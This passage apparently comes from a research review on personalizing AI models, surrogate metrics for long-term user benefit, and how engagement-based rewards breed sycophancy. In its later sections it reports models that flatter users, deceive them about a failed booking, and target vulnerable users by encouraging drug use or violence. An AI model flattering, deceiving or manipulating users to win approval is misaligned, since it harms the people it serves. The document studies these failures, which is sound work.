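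The reward model then scores each answer using both the request and the persona. For each request, the assistant writes 64 candidate answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a training pair. The assistant also sees the persona during training, so it can learn to answer the same question differently for different people.

The test covered 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. Each user's last five conversations were held out, and OpenAI's o3 judged the new answers against ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often the new answer won on fit with the user's persona and overall.

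| Model | Fit with persona | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Trained with rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Trained with rewards that use the persona | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| The same, with the persona in the prompt | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Training without any information about the user raised the overall score by 15.4 points, and using personas in the reward added another 3.4, so most of the improvement didn't come from personalization. The judge also worked from its own summary of the same history, so the test can't detect errors that both summaries share. For example, if a user once asked for several formal letters, both summaries may wrongly include a preference for formality.

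Ten people also compared answers on 50 turns each. They preferred the two versions trained on user interactions to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This confirms that the training improved the answers, but it doesn't show that personalization helped, because the comparison didn't include the version that ignored the user and the people were judging randomly chosen turns from other people's conversations.

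Training on 1,268 users with a few interactions each worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 users. Alexa's smart-home system also learned how to use a person's history from other people's data. Evidently, a system can learn much of how to personalize from many users, so it needs less data from each one.

### Changing the model for one user

Self-distillation uses one person's follow-up messages to change the model itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a version in which Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from the simulated user's replies. After 50 interactions, a Qwen3-8B judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time, and this rose to more than 95% after 200 interactions. These results matched or exceeded those from describing the user's preferences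 in the prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned.

Real users don't react to every answer, so 50 interactions would yield fewer than 50 useful replies. In WildChat, about 27% of user messages refine the previous request or comment on the answer. At that rate, getting 50 useful replies would take about 190 messages, and many of those replies would be about a single task rather than a lasting preference.

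Users also have no list of what a model changed in this way has learned about them. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HypReflect, which records guesses about the user, gives each a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as conversations accumulate. The guesses then guide self-distillation. In a flight-recommendation test where the only evidence was which flights each user had chosen, plain self-distillation raised accuracy from about 41% to between 62% and 74%, depending on the model. HypReflect added another 0.2 to 1.6 points. Its main advantage may be that a user could find a wrong guess and delete it.

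Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, avoid both training and written profiles. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. UPSHIFT records the average hidden state during the first answer in a conversation (h₀) and during a later answer, after the user has asked for changes (h₁). It then averages the differences over the user's S conversations:

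v = (1/S) Σₛ (hₛ,₁ − hₛ,₀).

When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of v to the hidden states at one layer. Averaging over conversations is meant to mostly cancel out changes of topic, such as from trains to hotels in one conversation and from Python to databases in another, while keeping a repeated request for shorter answers. If the differences between conversations are random, averaging over 60 conversations reduces this noise by a factor of about 7.7.

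To test UPSHIFT, the researchers built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles and gave each one 60 conversations of four rounds. A language model that knew the profile then compared answers on new topics, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the rating from 1364.0 to 1605.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 1341.9 to 1591.8 for Qwen3-32B. A model with a lead of that size should win about 80% of comparisons with the lower-rated one.

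Much of this gain does not seem to be personal either. When the researchers tested five of the simulated users with directions taken from other users, each user's own direction did better by only 32 to 105 points, which predicts a win rate of 55% to 65%. If those five are typical, another user's direction would have produced more than half of the gain. The simulated users may all have wanted similar changes, such as more detail, and averaging one user's conversations can't remove a preference that everyone shares. Subtracting the average direction of all users from one user's direction would isolate what is distinctive about that user, much as the hierarchical model compares a user with the population.

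The average Cider Chat user would also need nearly a year to have 60 conversations that each include at least one follow-up. A user who repeatedly asks for reassurance would get a direction that points toward flattery.

### What simulated users leave unproved

A simulated user has preferences written in advance and expresses them in every response. Tests with such users show that a method can recover a consistent preference from clear feedback, but not that real people have preferences consistent enough to recover, or that they reveal them before losing interest. A real user may want short answers on weekdays and long ones on Sundays, or dislike an answer that fits their own description of what they want. When a language model plays both the user and the judge, it may apply the same standard for a "casual" answer in both roles, and a real user might reject that standard.

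Large trials with real people have tested simpler kinds of personalization. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three assistants and had them discuss relationship advice with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One assistant remembered earlier sessions, one had a summary of the participants' answers to a long questionnaire, and one had no information about them.

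Over the five days, people changed how competent, useful and close they found the assistant, but more because of repeated use than personalization. The personalized versions did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study was designed to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits. The study also shows why comparing someone with their own past can mislead. Without the group whose assistant remembered nothing, a developer might have credited personalization with changes that also occurred without it.

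Akbulut and colleagues also summarize two trials by Kirk and colleagues. In the 2025 trial, access to earlier chats made the assistant seem more like a friend but did not make it more appealing to use. In the 2026 trial, people preferred answers from models trained on user preference data to both unpersonalized answers and answers from models that had only a description of the user in the prompt. This result is encouraging for methods that change the model, but it doesn't show that ordinary reactions would work as well as preference data.

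No published trial appears to have adapted a language-model assistant to each person based on their ordinary reactions and then tested it on the same people against a control group. Such a trial could randomly assign each person a version adapted to them, a version adapted to someone else, or the standard version. Including the version adapted to someone else matters because much of the apparent benefit of personalization in the tests of both personas and UPSHIFT did not depend on who the user was.

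## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term signals

A trial of personalized assistants would need months to show whether people were better off, but developers usually want to choose a version within weeks. Economists have the same problem when they study how a job-training program affects people's working lives. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use past data to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term signals, then use that prediction in place of the outcome in a new experiment to estimate the long-term effect before it happens.

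The method combines two datasets, neither of which is enough on its own.

| Dataset | Version each user had | Short-term signals | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Past users | Not needed | Known | Known |

Let W be the version (1 for new, 0 for old), S the signals, Y the long-term outcome, and X characteristics that the version can't change, such as the user's age. The developer uses the past data to estimate the surrogate index,

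μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome of past users with signals s and characteristics x. The developer then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment. The gap between the average index under the new version and under the old one is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest case, with random assignment and a linear relationship, this equals

γ₁ΔS₁ + γ₂ΔS₂ + …,

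where ΔS is the new version's effect on a signal and γ is how much the outcome rises with that signal in the past data. Suppose each extra point of copy rate goes with 0.2 points more benefit, and each extra point of return rate with 0.4. A version that raises copying by 5 points and returns by 2 then has a predicted effect of 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 points.

### Three assumptions

The estimate is correct under three conditions. In the formulas, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given".

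- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experiment, where Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes a user would have with each version, and likewise for S. Nothing that affects the signals or the outcome may also influence who gets which version, apart from X. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. Among users with the same signals and characteristics, the version makes no further difference to the outcome. The version's whole effect therefore has to pass through the signals, and no hidden factor may affect both the signals and the outcome.
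- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P is the dataset a user belongs to. The same signals must predict the same outcome in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't jointly test these assumptions. Testing surrogacy would require users whose version and long-term outcome are both known, and neither dataset has any.

Using more signals makes surrogacy more plausible. In one of the paper's examples, past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked on them often bought something. An index based only on clicks would overestimate purchases from a new clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity soon leave.

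### A better score and a worse outcome

Suppose that in past data, a 10-point rise in positive signals goes with a 5-point rise in the share of users who report benefit after three months, so γ is 0.5. A new version of an assistant raises positive signals by 10 points, partly by flattering users about their plans. The flattered users check their plans less carefully, which lowers the share who benefit by 8 points, an effect the signals don't capture.

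Predicted effect: 0.5 × 10 = +5 points

True effect: 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 points

Surrogacy fails here because two users with identical signals have different expected long-term outcomes, depending on which version of the assistant they use. Comparability also fails if the past users never encountered this kind of flattery.

A bigger experiment would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. If about half of users give positive signals and each version has 100,000 users, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted effect runs from about 4.8 to 5.2 points, treating γ as exact. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said that surrogate indices often give much narrower intervals than the long-term outcome would. The intervals don't account for error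 in the assumptions.

Athey and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to bound the prediction's error. If comparability holds and the developer assumes that other routes change the outcome by at most c points at any level of the signals, the true effect lies within c points of the prediction. With a prediction of +5 and c = 8, the true effect is between −3 and +13. The developer could be sure that the new version helps only if c were below 5, but can't determine c from the data.

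The 0.5 figure could be wrong even without flattery. People with easy tasks may send more positive signals and also benefit more, whatever the assistant does. If what the signals measure causes only 2 of the 5 points, the new version's true effect is 2 − 8 = −6. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes predicted long-term effects too large. Short-term engagement can then rise while long-term retention falls, which is called a "surrogate paradox".

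A team can also make a good surrogate unreliable by trying to raise it. In an example from the workshop, engagement on day 7 had predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. If the team sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement goes up, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before.

### Tests against real long-term outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job-training program with nine years of records. They treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment and three other sites as the past data. The program raised Riverside participants' average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters gave a similar estimate with a 35% smaller standard error.

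*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalization algorithms with controls. The researchers used the first 14 days of a daily measure to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the predicted effects with the measured ones.

They report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That can't be quite right, because the index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of comparisons and the full 63 days of data showed none in about 79%, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases. High agreement is also easy to achieve here, since a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with the full data 79% of the time.

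The launch results are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none had a significant harm. The index identified 65% of all versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. Netflix would therefore need about 54% more experiments to find as many good versions as it would with 63-day tests, but two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many experiments.

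This is good evidence that two weeks of a measure can predict two months of the same measure. But the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year employment rate, so each index predicted an outcome calculated partly from the same data. Neither test shows that one kind of outcome, such as copying, can predict another, such as learning.

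Later evaluations also mostly concern business measures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare a new combination of short-term metrics with its existing one. By the time of the paper, Netflix had adopted the new metric and calculated it for 257 tests.

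The experts at the 2026 workshop mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and long run. They listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, which is worrying for assistants. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, who were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. A developer who measured only the first month would have concluded that the controls reduced engagement.

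### Which outcome to predict

Retention is the easiest long-term outcome to record, and Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with it. But an index that predicts retention well may only help a developer find versions of an assistant that people keep using. A developer who cares about how the assistant affects users' lives would have to choose an outcome that the log doesn't record.

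The unaided tests discussed earlier would suit tutoring assistants, and the depression questionnaires would suit mental health assistants. For a coding assistant, the outcome could be whether the finished program still works months later, and for a companion, it could be how lonely its users are. A general assistant has all these uses, so measuring a single outcome would be misleading. For example, measuring only completed work could hide that users are learning less.

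### Trials lasting several weeks

Long-term trials of chatbots have mostly measured well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

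On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but socialized less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The trial didn't assign how long people used it, so lonely people may just talk to chatbots more.

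The trial can also be used to test whether time spent is a valid surrogate for emotional dependence. If it were, people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time each day would be equally dependent on average, whichever version they used. But at the same daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people with text (coefficient −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, p < 0.0001), so time alone fails this condition.

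An index based on usage time could also have favored the wrong version. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. The index would therefore have rated the voice worse for the extra minutes, hiding the advantage it had when time was held constant. Fang and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle which version was better overall, because holding time constant leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking. The advantages of voice also disappeared among people who used it longest.

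In a larger trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's hidden states, much as UPSHIFT does, to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend.

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the more distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The difference in attachment grew instead, and by the end people who had used the friendlier versions were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The 95% confidence interval was 0.05 standard deviations either way, narrow enough to rule out all but a very small benefit or harm.

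Both ratings and retention can be misleading. First-session ratings overstated how much people would like the friendlier versions later. Twenty-three percent of participants became more attached to their assistant while liking it less, and they could look satisfied in a log of return visits.

### Longer studies from 2026

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students. Loneliness fell in both groups, but very slightly faster among students with the app (a standardized coefficient of −0.03). The fall in the control group shows why the MIT and OpenAI result is hard to interpret. Flourish was built to improve well-being, so a general assistant might not have even the app's small effect.

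In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the ban ended. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Broader psychological well-being did not change detectably.

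More than 80% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that during the ban they had asked family, friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an assistant. ChatGPT may therefore replace some conversations with other people, an effect that behavioral signals don't capture. For example, if someone copies a recipe from ChatGPT and leaves satisfied, the log can't record that they would otherwise have asked a relative for one.

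Time spent was again a poor guide, since people who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had used ChatGPT for more months did. The evidence on loneliness is fairly good but not conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week.

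The trial also found that giving up AI had no significant effect on time spent working, but it didn't measure how much people got done. None of these trials measured learning.

The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mostly because heavy users spent less time with other people. Later use and later well-being were measured in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led to the heavy use. Still, the study does not support the idea that retention indicates benefit.

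### What a validated surrogate would require

None of this work provides a validated surrogate for an assistant's effect on its users' learning, completed work or well-being. Sigerson and colleagues mention chatbots only as products that may have a similar problem. Han and colleagues caution that even retention can be much harder to predict from an assistant's answers than hearts are.

To validate a surrogate, a company would need several long experiments that measure both early signals and later benefit. It could then check whether the versions that improved the signals also helped people. A large company could afford one such experiment. If half of users report benefit, about 4,400 replies per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point fall in the flattery example.

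Estimating the weight of each signal from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals. Slingshot AI's reward for its mental health chatbot combined 26 predicted behaviors using hand-chosen weights, so replacing those weights with estimates from experiments alone would take at least 26 long experiments.

Chance can also produce a false surrogate. If one version happens to get more contented users, its early signals and later outcomes both look better, even if the version had no effect. Across many experiments, signals and outcomes would then appear to move together. Sigerson and colleagues describe correcting for this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and measuring the effect on the signals in one half and on the outcome in the other.

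Even a valid index would estimate an average effect over many users. A developer couldn't check the prediction for one person, because that person provides only one three-month outcome every three months and can't spend the same three months with both versions.

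## How rewarding engagement can produce sycophancy

The flattery example in the discussion of surrogates assumed that a new version of an assistant had begun to flatter its users. There is an argument that training on engagement tends to produce such versions, even if no one at the company wants them. It has four steps:

1. People return to an assistant that pleases them.
2. Agreement pleases people, including when they are wrong.
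3. A return visit looks the same in the log whether the user came back for good advice or for agreement.
4. Training makes whatever raises the return rate more common.

### A candid answer and a flattering one

Suppose that the probability of a user returning is

Pr(return) = 0.5 × quality + 0.3 × agreement,

where quality and agreement each run from 0 to 1. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café. A candid answer explains that the rent would probably exceed the profits, and has a quality of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.1. A flattering one praises the plan and adds some useful advice about permits, for a quality of 0.6 and an agreement of 0.9.

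Candid: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43

Flattering: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57

Quality has the larger weight, but the answers differ by only 0.2 in quality and by 0.8 in agreement, so the flattering answer brings more people back. You can't tell from the return rate why they came back, because an answer with perfect quality and an agreement of 0.23 would also bring back 57% of users.

Training can amplify this modest difference until the assistant almost always chooses the flattering answer. If the return probability is the score in the earlier DPO formula, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.14/β). An assistant that initially gave each answer half the time would give the flattering one 80% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.9% with β = 0.02.

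The result depends on how much weight users give to agreement. If that weight is a, the flattering answer wins when

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9a > 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1a,

which means when a is above 0.125. Now suppose that users differ:

| Users | Weight on agreement | Return rate, candid | Return rate, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.05 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 45.0% | 75.0% |

If an assistant must treat everyone alike, the candid answer brings back more users (40.6%) than the flattering one (35.3%). An assistant that learns each user's weight brings back 41.2% by flattering only the 2%. Average quality falls only from 0.80 to 0.796, so a developer who looked at averages would see a small success. But one user in 50 now gets much worse advice, and these are the users most easily swayed by it.

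### Whether agreement brings people back

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the first two steps with advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

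In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic version also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Science* that covers three experiments with 2,405 people, and people again preferred the sycophantic models.

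However, the live experiment compared flattery with condemnation, not with balanced advice. The researchers instructed the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The conflicts were ambiguous, so some users were probably in the right, and some of the 13% may come from people avoiding a chatbot that had condemned them unfairly. The researchers also asked participants only about their intentions and didn't measure whether they came back.

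*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a fairer test, because it included a neutral option. In the experiment, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with 33.3% under an even split. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%. People did prefer the sycophantic assistant overall, but nearly half chose another one and would be disappointed if a developer gave everyone the most popular style.

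Hall and Hart's 2026 experiment suggests that whether rewarding engagement produces sycophancy depends partly on which signal the developer rewards. As Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or an ordinary popular model. People who used the validating chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. People who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that developed their thoughts further. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

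The learning was self-reported, so the experiment doesn't show that the challenging chatbot taught people more. But a developer who rewarded return visits would probably have favored the validating chatbot, while one who rewarded long messages would have favored the challenging one. Rewarding engagement can encourage friction as well as agreement. BlenderBot, for example, became more controversial after Meta optimized it for replies.

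Most evidence from ordinary use is about approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of Anthropic and academic researchers, searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some cases Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote personal messages that users sent and later regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

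Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. This fits the argument, but it is only a correlation. Risky conversations were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, where users might give higher ratings regardless of what the assistant wrote. Also, only a small minority of users give ratings, and these mostly reflect how they felt before acting on the advice.

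There is a little evidence about behavior too, though it is also only correlational. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, links continued conversation to chatbots endorsing users' delusions or telling them their ideas had grand significance, as well as to the romantic messages and claims of sentience mentioned earlier.

### Whether users can tell agreement from quality

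The third step would fail if users noticed flattery and discounted it, but most don't seem to. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, without being told how the two differed. Most did not notice the effect of sycophancy on the answers. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to factors such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Another noticed that one chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes while the other just validated ideas, but thought their own prompt wording might be the cause. One participant had a mistaken theory about why a model was failing, and rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it disagreed. Training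 on that rating would have penalized a correct answer.

People can sometimes tell the difference when they try several assistants in a row. In the experiment with three styles, those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Those who chose the sycophantic one mainly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The share who cited useful advice as their reason did not differ detectably between the groups. Some users may therefore know that they are choosing comfort over advice, but the log can't record that either.

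### Training on simulated approval

The fourth step requires an experiment in which someone trains a model on users' reactions and watches what happens. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users. A language model played each user and decided whether to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these reactions with KTO, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising. They used four situations:

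| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Apparent success | To pretend that the booking had worked |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience afterwards | To leave out the risks |

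The original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way, except in the fourth situation and in its tendency to agree about politics. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned it.

A model will unsurprisingly learn to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. In the more important experiment, only a small share of the users in the first situation were "gameable", meaning that the model could win their approval with harmful answers. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not say that these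 users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

The targeting in the café example did not require a long record for each person. The model learned from many users which cues went with gameable feedback, then applied this to new people who showed the same cues. The better personalization methods discussed earlier need little data from each user for the same reason.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations but backfired with bookings. The model stopped lying about them but learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

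Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original model, since general tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behavior. Safety data improved the scores of models that were still harmful with vulnerable users.

The obvious weakness is that the researchers invented the users. Real people who want to relapse may not thank an assistant for encouraging them, and they may not reveal their vulnerability so plainly. The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained this way will learn to exploit such users if they exist and it can recognize them, but it doesn't show how many there are. The rewards were also thumbs ratings, and no public experiment appears to have trained an assistant on real return visits and then measured whether it became more sycophantic.

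### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case also involved thumbs ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

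OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on May 2, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

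The café example can show how this might happen. Suppose that the main reward measures quality perfectly, and that the developer adds return probability with weight w:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × Pr(return).

The candid answer leads by 0.2 − 0.34w, so the flattering one scores higher only when w is above 0.59. Even a small weight can reward sycophancy, though, because when two answers have the same quality, the one that agrees more with the user scores higher at any weight above zero. Training compares many answers of similar quality, which may be why Meta's assistant learned its cheerful farewells with a weight of only 0.1 on hearts. In practice, the main reward also measures quality imperfectly, so approval will determine which answer scores higher in some cases where quality does differ.

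OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Since a thumbs rating is explicit feedback, the case shows what can happen when a company rewards user approval in general. It bears on implicit signals only indirectly, mainly because OpenAI considered usage patterns as well as ratings from its A/B tests when deciding on the release. Neither clearly indicated a problem. The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company has not published an experiment in which it removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model, so how much that signal contributed remains uncertain.

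### Memory and personalization

An assistant needs information about a user to tailor its flattery, and memory supplies some of it. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later studies have found effects that vary with the model and with how it stores information about the user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed with a user more when they had a profile of that user drawn from past conversations. But profiles did not have this effect on Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building them, and information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

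The way a system stores memories also affects sycophancy. Many systems extract short facts from old chats and discard the rest. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared this with giving the model the full old chats. Using extracted memories made sycophantic answers 2.38 times as common on a science test and 1.55 times as common on a moral one. The researchers suspected that extraction discards useful context. For example, a memory might record that a user believes a certain diet cures migraines, but not that the assistant had explained why it doesn't. Summaries of the whole chat led to less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length tested.

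Other work measures comfort separately from agreement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models information about users who were asking for advice. In moral disputes, seven of the nine used significantly more emotionally validating language, but personalization did not systematically change whom they blamed. On open-ended questions, personalization again made the models more validating, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. An assistant that is kind about a mistake but still calls it a mistake is not sycophantic in the sense used here.

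Some of these effects might come from having any profile at all. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which the model answers with no profile, with the user's profile, or with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If the other person's profile increases agreement as much as the user's own, the model is not tailoring its agreement to the user.

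All these studies change the user information available to the model when it answers. They don't train the model on that user's reactions, which would reward tailored flattery. The results suggest that memory can raise sycophancy even without such training, and a system also trained on each person's return visits could be more sycophantic.

### Sycophancy without engagement

Engagement cannot be the only cause, because models trained mainly on other feedback also agree too much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Several of the models were open ones that anyone can download and run, so their developers have no log of return visits from most users.

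Paid annotators are one likely source of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people comparing answers, and reward models trained on such comparisons, tended to prefer answers that matched the user's stated views. Both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Annotators have no reason to come back to the assistant, so this preference doesn't depend on engagement. In a later study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues, a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness still sometimes preferred the answer with the greater risk of disempowering the user.

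Replacing engagement with annotators' judgments would therefore not remove sycophancy, but it should make targeting individual users harder. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn to please annotators in general.

Training a model to be friendly can also make it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measured this by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that a model gets wrong both times cancel out, leaving only the errors that the user's belief caused. Models trained to be warmer made more of these errors. Meta's training on hearts made its assistant more effusive, so rewarding friendliness may increase agreement with false beliefs even if nobody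 rewards agreement itself.

### When engagement reflects real value

The argument also assumes that agreement is worth less than the signal suggests, which is not always true. If a user asks whether a proof is correct and it is, the assistant should say so. Some people want comfort rather than advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from ChatGPT users. Some complained that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, but others described it as support they could not get elsewhere. One person who had supported people with severe depression called it a form of healing.

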